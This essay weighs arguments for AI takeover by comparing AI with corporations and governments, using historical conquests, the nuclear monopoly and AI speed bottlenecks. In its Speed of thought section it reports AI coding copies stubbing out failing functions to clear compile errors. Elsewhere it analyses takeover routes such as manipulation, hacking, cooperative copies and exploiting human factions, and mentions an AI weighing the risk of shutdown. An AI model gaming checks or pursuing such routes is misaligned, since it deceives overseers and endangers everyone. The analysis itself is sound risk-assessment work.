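# What Could an AI Do That Governments and Corporations Cannot? How to Assess Arguments for AI Takeover

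## The takeover argument and the objection from corporations and states

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world's future and humans, even acting together, can no longer reverse it. Arguments that this could happen usually concern a superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), gave an early definition of this kind and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields.

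One objection to these arguments starts from existing institutions, meaning organised bodies of people that act over time, such as corporations, governments, armies and alliances. A large corporation designs products that no single person could, and a state can raise taxes and field an army. Both pursue goals that may differ from what most people want, yet no institution has taken over the world. If more-than-human ability and questionable goals were enough, one should have done so by now. Anyone who expects an AI to succeed therefore has to explain what it could do that institutions cannot.

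### The argument and its three steps

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, breaks the takeover argument into three steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk to humanity's survival or long-run future.

The argument begins with the claim that advanced AI systems will have goals. Goal-directed systems are useful because an owner can give them an objective and leave the planning to them. Training may also produce such systems unintentionally. A more theoretical reason comes from coherence arguments, according to which a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent, and so gradually moves towards consistently pursuing one aim.

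The next claim in Grace's outline is that these goals will be bad for humans, about as bad as an empty universe. Almost any goal gives its holder a reason to control energy, materials and whatever else might help, which puts it in conflict with everyone else who needs them. It is also easy to find goals that work well for a while and then become deadly, such as Grace's example of an AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue. Even if people agreed on a safe goal, nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into a trained system.

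The last step is that AI systems with bad goals would be able to overpower humanity. They could do this quickly, through exceptional skill at strategy and technology design, perhaps after repeatedly improving themselves. It could also happen slowly, as systems more intelligent than people gather more and more of the world's power and resources.

Grace and others have objections to all three steps, but the comparison with institutions bears most directly on capability. Human police can deal with a system that has terrible goals but no means to act on them. It therefore makes sense to grant the two claims about goals and test the claim that an AI could win.

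### Grace's substitution

Grace objects by repeating the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable. Its goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, for three reasons. Useful goals that stop short of catastrophe are hard to find. A firm that cares only about revenue may serve its owners well until it has enough influence to harm society openly. And no one has a procedure for giving a corporation exactly the goals they want it to have. A group of such corporations, of a size likely to occur, could then take control of the future from humans. They might do so quickly, using technology and schemes beyond anyone else's reach, or gradually, because a corporation is far more intelligent than a person and so gains power and resources more easily.

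Few people believe this conclusion. Grace grants that the corporate version of the argument identifies real problems, but adds that people do not generally consider them a threat to human existence. Perhaps corporations do not destroy the world because they consist of humans who can restrain them, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. Grace replies that the original argument must then include these factors and show that they restrain corporations but would not restrain an AI.

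Grace's reasoning is modest and, as far as it goes, hard to fault. She applies the reasons given for expecting AI takeover to corporations, gets a result that almost everyone rejects, and infers that those reasons need a further premise to support the conclusion. She does not infer that AI is safe because corporations are. Assessing the takeover argument as a whole, she writes that existential risk from AI seems a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely. The substitution works at least as well with states, which have most of what corporations have and also command armies.

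A defender of the takeover argument could answer that substituting corporations for AI is sloppy. Grace admits that a couple of parts of the argument do not carry over (the reasons about machine-learning training make no sense for a company) but says they do not seem integral. She may be dismissing them a little too quickly. Training might give an AI goals that nobody chose and nobody can see, whereas a firm's aims are recorded in memos and contracts and known to its employees, so a court or a journalist can discover them. She also notes that corporate goals overlap enough with human ones for many people to be glad that corporations exist. So the two cases may well differ partly in how bad the goals are. This helps the defender less than it seems to, because worse goals give a system more reason to seize control but no additional means of doing so.

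### Chiang and Alexander

A more popular version of the dispute, four years earlier, was mostly about goals. Elon Musk had described an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries, redesigns itself to be more effective, and eventually destroys civilisation to turn the Earth's surface into strawberry fields. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News, answered that technology start-ups already behave this way, or would like to, growing exponentially, destroying their competitors and ignoring the consequences. In Chiang's view, the strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is really a good idea. Corporations lack it as well. The people in charge of them presumably have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He thought that technologists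 sincerely feared AI, and that they had imagined it as "a devil in their own image". He was far more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted the likeness and explained it by arguing that evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and that each overrides whatever else people value. Knowing what people value does not prevent this; Facebook's staff know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He thought a future superintelligence would probably be another such optimiser.

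Alexander denied that the likeness was a reason to dismiss the worry about AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in their mechanism, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that fusion power will therefore never come. He also thought little of the diagnosis of projection, the habit of attributing one's own traits to others, because a determined reader can find such resemblances anywhere. He illustrated this with a mock theory that Einstein imagined black holes because star physicists suck up university funding. And Bostrom at Oxford and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the worry before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

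Several readers commented under the post that Alexander had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI as a way to look at it. They are right about the essay's main subject. But Chiang also wrote that the fears need not reflect a real threat, and Alexander has the better argument on that claim, because a resemblance between two things does not make either of them harmless or imaginary.

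However, his reply does not answer Grace's objection. The example of the stars does not undermine her comparison, because her argument requires only that the stated reasons apply to both cases. She then asks what separates them, which neither Chiang nor Alexander asked. They compared the goals of corporations and AI systems, and said very little about what each could do.

### Three forms of superintelligence

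Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a vocabulary for differences in ability. It distinguishes three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A system that programmed an operating system in one minute would be an example.

A collective superintelligence is a system made up of many smaller intellects. Its overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", according to the book's definition, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces. An imaginary planet with today's technology and a million times today's population would qualify.

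A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains this by comparing humans with other animals: a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, however long they were given.

The introductory site AISafety.info argues that corporations come closest to the collective form because their strength comes from dividing work. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because each job can be split into pieces small enough for one person. Groups can also pool what their members know. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions averaging many people's guesses, trivia teams choosing the answer their members find most credible, and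 markets.

None of this makes the organisation quick. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in as fast as any individual would, but the company's own cleverness went into its procedures, which managers may have taken months or years to work out. Adding people also doesn't reliably improve an organisation's best idea. AISafety.info supposes that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity from scratch, as Einstein did.

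Corporations are not superintelligences by Bostrom's definitions. A collective superintelligence must far outperform every current system, and corporations are among those systems. Bostrom also excluded them in 1998, arguing that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, one cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

This does not defeat Grace's objection, because she sets a lower bar, at systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A large firm or a government meets that bar at many tasks that matter for power. If a takeover requires only an AI somewhat better than the best human, then institutions are fair counterexamples and seriously weaken the argument. If it requires superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, institutions are not counterexamples, but the defender then has to show that AI systems will become that capable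 and that the abilities they gain along the way are the kind that win control.

### What an AI might have that institutions lack

Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, on Arbital, is the fullest early attempt to name the differences between the two. He agrees that corporations are strongly superhuman at work that divides well. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But he argues that when work does not divide, a corporation is only about as good as its best member. In 2010, before computers mastered Go, a company the size of Microsoft could have found its strongest player, but it would not have played much above that player's level.

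He then lists what would set a superintelligence apart, using the example of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could improve its own basic algorithms, which a corporation made of human brains cannot do. It could think much faster along a single line of reasoning, and solve problems that need one big brain, where a company has to hire more people and have them talk to each other. It could run more copies of itself, all perfectly cooperative, as computing power became available. It might turn a two-month lead over the next AI project into an enormous one. It might overcome a lack of material resources at the start, for instance by designing its own organisms or nanotechnology, or by manipulating people with superhuman skill. It might use tactics that no human has imagined, and act before humans or corporations could react.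 It would also be motivated to kill everyone who stood in its way.

That last item is about goals and belongs to the earlier part of the takeover argument. The others are about capability, and they make up most of the proposed advantages of AI over institutions when combined with hacking, which is not on the list.

Yudkowsky offers them as potential differences. He calls it a fallacy to argue that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations, but only to the extent that one accepts the differences as relevant to the question at hand. So although he and Grace disagree, they reach nearly the same conclusion, that someone still has to check each proposed difference. Three questions apply to each one.

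1. Do institutions lack the capability?
2. Would the AI have it?
3. Would it be enough for takeover?

A pocket calculator shows why the list needs more than two items. It can multiply two eight-digit numbers faster than any person, or even a whole ministry of clerks working by hand. But this ability gives the calculator no power, because it cannot turn its results into money, allies or weapons. Any advantage from fast arithmetic goes to the person using the calculator.

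The other two questions are also needed. An AI might well learn to lobby a legislature, and influence over laws is a kind of power, but firms lobby legislatures every day and this has not led to a takeover. An exact weather forecast for a year ahead would be very useful to an army, and no institution can produce one. But weather is chaotic, and Grace gives it as an example of something AI probably could not predict much further ahead than humans do.

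The answers will seldom be a simple yes or no. Institutions may have a capability to some degree and an AI to a greater degree, in which case the size of the gap matters. Capabilities also combine. Fast arithmetic doesn't make a calculator dangerous, but a guided missile depends on it. We therefore have to ask whether all of an AI's abilities together would be enough for a takeover, as well as whether each would be enough alone.

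## Which institutions to compare, and why none has taken over

Whether institutions lack a capability depends on which institution an assessor considers and how much AI they compare it with. The assessor has to make both choices before looking at any evidence, and a careless choice can determine the answer regardless of the evidence.

### Choosing the two sides

The comparator is the human side of the comparison, which may be one person, a firm, a state, or all of humanity with the AI tools that people already use. If a future AI system could design a passenger airliner alone, about as well as Boeing does, it would be far superhuman compared with one person, since no single engineer could do this. It would have no advantage in quality over Boeing, although it might be faster or cheaper. A state can buy the design from Boeing and order a thousand of the aircraft, or forbid anyone to fly them,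 so the system would have very little advantage over a state. If the comparator is humanity with its current tools, the system has to beat engineers who use AI software themselves, and matching the Boeing of ten years ago would not show that it can.

People often call a system superhuman once it outperforms the best expert, but it may still not outperform the organisation that employs that expert.

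When work can't be divided, though, an organisation does about as well as one person, as in Yudkowsky's Go example. Arbital says the same of corporate strategy. Nobody knows a reliable way to pool many people's strategic judgement, so a company usually plans less well than its smartest employee could. If that is right, an AI that plans better than the best human strategist also plans better than most institutions. This supports the takeover argument, but the claim rests on a few examples and has not been measured. A government can at least choose between several advisers' plans, and it keeps records of past failures.

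The AI side of the comparison also needs to be defined carefully, since it may be one system, many copies of one system, or all the AI systems in the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on this subject, Katja Grace notes that the copies of one AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still be in no position to take over. Different people might run the copies for different purposes, as usually happens with a new technology. An argument that counts all AI systems as one side therefore has to show that they would act together.

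In the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared a single AI project with the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even then, its output would be worth only about ten trillion dollars a year, which he called a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. One commenter replied that this standard was too demanding, because a project need only overcome the part of the world that matters for control, such as the armies, and could steal what it did not produce. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs.

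Both men were asking whether a capability would be enough for takeover. Answering that requires comparing the AI with all of humanity, since a takeover is something that humans acting together can no longer reverse. To test whether institutions lack a capability, the AI should be compared with the strongest single institution that has any of it, because the objection relies on that institution's record.

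### Governments as the fairer comparison

Grace chose corporations for her substitution, but one reply is that they are too weak. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, and if the most powerful AI systems pose the largest risks, the most powerful human organisations should too.

Governments have a much less comforting record. They have built nuclear arsenals that many people consider a serious danger to humanity, and they have apparently come close to using them several times. Some governments have seized enormous power at home and brought disaster on millions of people. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever.

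The two records also depend on each other. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and a strong government might well weaken any company that threatened to become its rival. So companies may behave well partly because governments restrain them. Grace herself says that "humans and other organized human groups" can keep the problems caused by large organisations under control. That control is one reason companies have not taken over, but it would protect people from an AI only if governments could control the AI as well.

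The reply is right that an assessor should include governments, but including them supports the takeover argument less than it first appears to. Governments show that powerful organisations can do terrible harm, but takeover requires control of the whole world, which no government or company has achieved. Governments also have more of the relevant capabilities than companies do, including armies, courts and intelligence services, so an AI has more to surpass.

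### Three explanations

One possible reason an institution has not taken over the world is that it had no means of defeating everyone else and then governing them, even with loyal members and freedom to act as it chose. Another is that it did not want to, because the prize was not worth the danger or its leaders thought conquest wrong. It may also have had both the means and the desire, but rivals or its own members stopped it.

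Only the explanation from inability concerns a missing capability. A state that declines to use its army still has the army, and when two equally strong armies fight to a standstill, each would have beaten a weaker opponent. Failing to overcome a rival is also a kind of inability in ordinary speech, but the distinction matters here because what the AI would need depends on the explanation. If institutions were unable to take over, the AI would need an ability that none of them has, or far more of one than any of them has. If they were unwilling, an AI with the same abilities and different goals might succeed. If their own members stopped them, the AI would need subordinates who do not refuse orders, and a later section considers whether copies of an AI would be such subordinates. If rivals stopped them, the AI would need a lead over its rivals.

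The fact that no institution has taken over is therefore weaker evidence against AI takeover than it looks. A defender of the takeover argument can grant that states have every relevant capability and still expect an AI to succeed where they have not. But the defender then has to show that the AI would want control and that nobody could stop it. The second is hard to show because an AI would face the same governments that restrain companies today, and people would have their own AI systems to use against it.

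Arbital's discussion of ordinary companies is mostly about the limits of their abilities, but it also describes how rivals and members hold a company back. A company faces other companies of its size, alliances of larger ones, governments, public opinion and trading partners. Much of the pressure falls on managers personally. If a company had a competitor's chief executive murdered, most of the profits would go to shareholders, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. And although tobacco companies have at times acted like psychopaths, even they consist of people who would object to their own destruction. An AI has no obvious reason to share that objection. It might not care about prison either, although the prospect of being shut down or retrained could deter it in a similar way.

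Few historical cases test any one of these explanations in isolation, because several usually apply at once. Three come closest. In two of them, a small organisation conquered a large territory, and in the third, a state with an extraordinary lead did not attempt conquest.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company received its charter in 1600 as a trading company. According to Inkstick Media's *The Company and the State*, it could call on the Royal Navy from the start, and in 1661 it gained the right to raise ships and soldiers and to make war or peace. *The First Predator*, an essay in the Indian magazine Open, reports that the company's head office had only 35 permanent employees a century after its founding.

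Its conquests began in earnest at Plassey, in Bengal, in June 1757. Robert Clive commanded about 3,100 men, about 2,100 of them Indian, against an army of roughly 50,000. He won largely because he had persuaded Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's leading generals, to change sides. At Buxar in 1764, around 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000. The following year the Company obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions of India. It captured the Mughal capital, Delhi, in 1803, and by 1858 it ruled about 1.9 million square kilometres.

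Figures for the size of the East India Company's army vary, but all of them are very large for a company. The University of Nottingham's *Rule and resistance* gives nearly 100,000 soldiers by the turn of the nineteenth century, while Cartwright, in *The Armies of the East India Company*, says that the Company eventually employed over 250,000. Both can be true if the second figure is for a later date. But some popular accounts give 260,000 for 1803, which is very hard to reconcile with the Nottingham figure.

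Historians disagree about why the Company won. The National Army Museum in London credits superior European training and weapons, which would make this a case of technological advantage. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, doubts this explanation. Indian rulers hired so many European mercenaries that military knowledge spread to both sides, and the Company's army consisted mainly of Indian soldiers under a few European officers. He also does not accept that the Europeans won by being unusually devious, because Indian manuals on statecraft had recommended intrigue since ancient times.

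Roy himself attributes the Company's success to its revenue. All the powers fighting over the remains of the Mughal Empire needed money for war. Most of them obtained soldiers by granting tax concessions and land rights to military commanders, which left the ruler with less revenue for the next war, and several of these states shrank as they fought. Only the Company raised its revenue while it kept fighting. Geography helped, because land on the Ganges plain may have yielded up to four times as much as land in the dry interior, but other rulers had held fertile land and lost it. Roy thinks the Company's institutions also mattered, particularly its practice of offering landlords property rights they could sell in return for their compliance. The Company could then pay a growing regular army while its rivals relied more and more on mercenaries.

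Roy's account fits the course of the conquest better than the museum's. Better drill might explain a victory at Buxar, but the wars with the Indian states went on until 1849, so rivals had plenty of time to copy drill, though they could not copy Bengal's tax revenue. The two explanations also overlap, because steady pay keeps a trained army together. The Company also had local supporters. According to a book review in Open, Roy has argued that many Indians distrusted other Indian rulers and preferred the Company.

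So the Company's decisive advantage was a steady income, which it spent on soldiers, rather than an intellectual ability that its rivals lacked. The conquest wasn't planned in London either. The Company's men in India kept conquering even though, as Roy notes, mainstream political opinion in Britain condemned conquest for at least thirty years after Plassey as contrary to the interests of a trading company.

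Some of this carries over to AI. A system with a commercial goal could come to seek power because it was useful, and could pay people to do what it could not do itself. The case also shows that a corporation can take over territory, since the Company conquered much of a subcontinent. But the Company had a charter and a navy behind it. An AI that tried to hire an army would have neither, and modern states do not allow private armies of that size on their territory. The conquest also took about a century, and the Company did not keep its power. A series of financial crises led to government bail-outs and then to closer state control. In 1858, after the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the British government took over the Company's territories. The state that had given the Company its powers was strong enough to take them back, so the Company never escaped human control in the sense that takeover requires.

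### Cortés and Pizarro

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about forecasts of advanced AI, uses the Spanish conquests in America to argue that a small force can take over with much less than overwhelming strength. He argues against what he calls a simplistic model of military takeover, in which whoever takes over the world must first be more powerful than the rest of it combined. Christiano's 10,000-fold estimate is a calculation of this type.

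*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI Impacts post in which he made the argument, describes Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire. Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had over 200,000. He reached the capital and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won.

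Francisco Pizarro arrived in the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, ambushed him, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppets, put down rebellions and fought one another, and they did not gain complete control until 1572.

Kokotajlo argues that technology explains only part of the Spaniards' success. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder ran out. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the Spaniards also succeeded through cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which they owed to experience. They had conquered foreign peoples before, and Pizarro could learn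 from Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders and often misjudged them.

The most serious objection came from Matthew Barnett, who argued in a comment on the post that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main cause of the Spanish victories. He cited estimates that these diseases eventually killed 90 to 95 per cent of the native population. In Peru, smallpox arrived before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases and Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century.

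Kokotajlo first claimed only that small forces can win in this way "in times of chaos & disruption". He dropped that caveat after reading three histories. His best evidence is a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men. Plague played no part, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo also argued that losing nine-tenths of its people would make an empire only about ten times weaker, when it had outnumbered the invaders by thousands to one.

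That last argument is weak. An empire that has lost its commanders and its food supply may be unable to fight at all, so its strength can fall much further than its population. The example of Albuquerque is a better reply, but he only had to hold ports, and his ships were probably a larger advantage than Kokotajlo allows. The order of events in Mexico partly supports both sides. Cortés captured the emperor before the epidemic reached the capital, so disease cannot explain the capture, but the epidemic struck before the final siege and may well have decided it. For Peru, Barnett's explanation is stronger, since Pizarro met an empire that smallpox had already split.

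The claim that 500 men conquered Mexico leaves out Cortés's local allies, who made up most of his army. At the final siege, at most about one in eighty of his soldiers was Spanish. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and expected to keep a good position afterwards, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them. Kokotajlo replied, in a comment under Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, that an AI would have human allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which an AI advises one faction and somehow ends up in charge.

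The conquerors won because they could exploit divisions among other people to raise an army, with help from novel weapons and, at least in Peru, from disease. Institutions can do this too, as Plassey also shows, so the ability is not unique to AI. But an attacker's initial strength is a poor guide to the strength it can gather, so an assessor should not reject a takeover argument merely because the AI begins with few resources.

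It is less clear that an AI would benefit from its opponents' inexperience. The Aztecs had no warning that people like Cortés existed, whereas governments and companies already study AI systems and argue about what they might do. Japan in the 1850s faced Western powers with far better technology, but it modernised without being conquered. An AI would also run on hardware that people own, at least at first, whereas the Spaniards did not need the Aztecs' permission to exist. The conquests were also regional, and people who would join an outsider against a neighbouring empire may act differently if they can see that the outsider will rule them too.

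### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom discusses the period as a possible example of a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The United States did not rule the world, and people disagree about whether it could have.

*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that a four-year lead in such weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage, but its cost figures suggest that the advantage took time to develop. With the cost of the Manhattan Project included, the bombs of 1945 did about as much damage for the money as conventional firebombing. They did not become about ten times cheaper until 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 and the monopoly had already ended.

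A commenter under Grace's guide doubted that an early attack would have worked. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. It had good air defences, the bombs had to travel by aircraft, and the loss of a few cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) also judges the American lead too small for dominance. These doubts are persuasive for 1945 and 1946, when there were very few bombs, but less so for 1949, just before the first Soviet test.

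Some people did want the United States to use its nuclear lead. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a US defence document, says that Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others reasoned that Stalin's Soviet Union deserved preventive war as much as Hitler's Germany had. Russell's position was more conditional. Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for war from calling for a threat of war, and explains that Russell hoped the threat would make the Soviets accept world government or international control of atomic energy. In 1946 the American government tried a milder course with the Baruch plan, which would have handed its monopoly to a United Nations agency. Stalin refused because the Western side could have outvoted him. Historians are still puzzled about why the United States went no further. George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) is about this question, and Blackwell's review says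 that Quester leaves no hypothesis unexamined.

Bostrom offers several reasons why a human organisation might not use such a lead, and argues that an AI might not share them. One is that people value additional resources less as they acquire more. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. The gamble leaves it with the same amount of land on average (0.1 × 10 = 1), so an actor that valued every square kilometre equally would be indifferent. If the value of territory grows only with its square root, the gamble is worth about 0.32 times as much as the state's current territory (0.1 × √10), and the state should refuse. An AI whose goal had no such diminishing returns might take the gamble if the chance of success were even slightly above ten per cent.

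People also follow rules that don't maximise anything. They settle for what is good enough, refuse certain acts whatever the benefit, or act as they think someone in their position should. Uncertainty also discourages them from taking an unprecedented and irreversible step, since revolutions often fail to bring what their leaders promised. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might see the situation more clearly.

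Another reason is distrust among the conspirators. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude fifteen more. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. An AI would not have this problem if it were a single agent.

The last reason is that world conquest by nuclear war would have killed enormous numbers of people. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, adds that the public might not have supported it. Bostrom notes that a greater lead would reduce the harm. A country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would find a first strike far more tempting.

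This account is plausible for the United States but more speculative for AI. An AI need not have unlimited ambitions. Wu points out that a system with several objectives would have to weigh them against each other, and might not choose the course that leads to world control. It might also be cautious if a failed attempt would mean being shut down. The losses expected from a war deterred the United States partly because of its motives, but also because it lacked the capability to disarm the Soviet Union easily and without bloodshed. An AI that cared nothing for human life would be less deterred by such losses, but it would still have to survive the war and keep its power supply.

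The advantage in this case was a lead in a single weapon. The country that held it did not take over mainly because it was unwilling to accept the consequences of using it, though in the early years it probably also lacked the ability. An actor's restraint is therefore poor evidence that it lacks power, and an AI system with different motives might not hold back. Such a lead can also be short. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first bomb exploded in July 1945, and the Soviet Union had its own four years later. Wu adds that rivals need only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the strength to dominate. An AI project with a similar lead would have to turn it into control before any rival became strong enough to resist.

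## Speed of thought

Serial speed is how fast one line of reasoning advances, as opposed to how many lines run at once. An institution can add lines by hiring people, but it cannot make any of them faster. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs ten minutes to find a good move. Ten thousand grandmasters with a thousandth of that time, 0.6 seconds each, would produce ten thousand first impressions, and a vote would only pick out the most common one. In principle each could examine a different reply, but 0.6 seconds is too short even to assign the replies. A long calculation also has to proceed in order, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

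Yudkowsky makes this point on Arbital, writing that "speed does not parallelize". He also cites Kasparov versus the World, a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a crowd of internet users who voted on their moves. The crowd had a day for each move, so the game, like his Go example, is evidence about quality rather than speed.

Serial speed is the proposed AI advantage that institutions most clearly lack, because their members think at human speed and meetings slow them down further. Their rivals, regulators and courts have the same limits. The historical record therefore contains no organisation that thought a hundred times faster than its opponents, so we can't learn from it how one would fare.

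Institutions have fast machines for narrow jobs. For example, a trading firm's software places orders in a fraction of a second, without waiting for a person to approve them. So institutions lack serial speed only in work that still needs human thought, and there will be less of that work as they adopt AI.

### How fast current systems work

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example of how fast language models can work. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days.

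The copies produced 690 million tokens in that time, or about 730 a second. That is about 11 tokens a second for each of the 64 copies. At the usual rough conversion of three-quarters of a word per token, each copy wrote about 500 words a minute, averaged around the clock, including time spent waiting. Adults read English prose at very roughly 240 words a minute and type at 40 or 50. So one copy wrote about twice as fast as a person reads, and all 64 together wrote more than a hundred times as fast. People read code more slowly than prose, which widens the gap.

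Nobody could have read all this as it appeared. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects the same problem in academic publishing, where one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He gives no measurements, but the figures from Bun make the claim easy to believe.

But tokens per second is a poor measure of useful thought. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 690 working days in total. If all 64 copies ran throughout, they ran for a combined 704 days. By that estimate, a copy that wrote ten times as fast as a typist got about as much done in 24 hours as an engineer does in a working day. Each copy probably did somewhat better than that, because 64 was the peak number. Even so, the project seems to have finished quickly mainly because many copies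 shared the work (see the next section), and much less because each one was fast.

AI can also produce a lot of text without making much progress. At their peak the copies wrote 1,300 lines a minute, but none of that code worked yet. When Sumner asked them to remove the compilation errors, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) found a similar gap at a software company. Between July 2025 and April 2026, token spending per developer on one AI tool rose about 20-fold, while the number of changes each developer submitted rose about 1.7-fold.

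A better measure of speed of thought is the time a system takes to reach a correct result, including the time spent checking it. A model that writes slowly but needs few attempts may be faster by this measure.

### The bottleneck formula

A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, which limits what a gain elsewhere can achieve. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard argument in 1967, for programs of which only a part can run on many processors at once. The same arithmetic works for thought. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and becomes *k* times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

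1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *k*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 spent thinking and 40 spent waiting for physical things such as deliveries and experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 60 days shrink to 0.6, and the project takes 40.6 days, which is about 2.5 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 0.6 days. The speedup depends heavily on how much of the project is thinking, as the table shows for other 100-day projects.

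| Days of thinking | Days of waiting | Total with thinking 10 times faster | Total with thinking 100 times faster | Gain at 100 times | Limit of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 82 | 80.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60 | 40 | 46 | 40.6 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 19 | 10.9 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 1.99 | 50.3 | 100 |

If 40 days of a plan are spent waiting, it hardly matters whether the AI thinks a hundred or a million times faster than people. A takeover argument that relies on a huge speed-up therefore needs an estimate of how much of the plan's time is spent thinking.

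The formula treats waiting time as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. A mind that runs 100 times faster can fit 4,000 days of thinking into 40 days of waiting, and might use them to design one experiment that replaces five. The time saved depends on how much planning can replace trial and error, which varies by field. Waiting can also get longer if a fast stage sends a slow one more work than it can handle.

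The speed of some activities depends mainly on how fast someone can think. A computer can test a new program within minutes, so software development consists mostly of thought and computation. Trading depends on information that is already in electronic form, and exchanges complete orders almost instantly. In an attack on a computer network, the target machine responds to each command at once, and the attacker then has to work out what to do next. Defenders can also disconnect an infected machine quickly, but a permanent repair may take longer because they have to test it and get the owners of many machines to install it.

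In other cases, outside events limit how fast the work can go. Researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents deaths over five years have to follow patients for five years. Builders have to wait for materials to arrive and concrete to harden. The law usually fixes the date of an election, so a party that plans its campaign in an afternoon still has to wait for polling day.

Most large undertakings contain both kinds of work. An AI could design a factory very quickly, but someone would then have to build it. A takeover must also end in control of physical things, such as weapons, power stations and the computers the AI runs on. Some of the plan will therefore go only as fast as physical work allows, unless the AI can take over existing equipment through a network or get people to hand it over.

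### What happened in software

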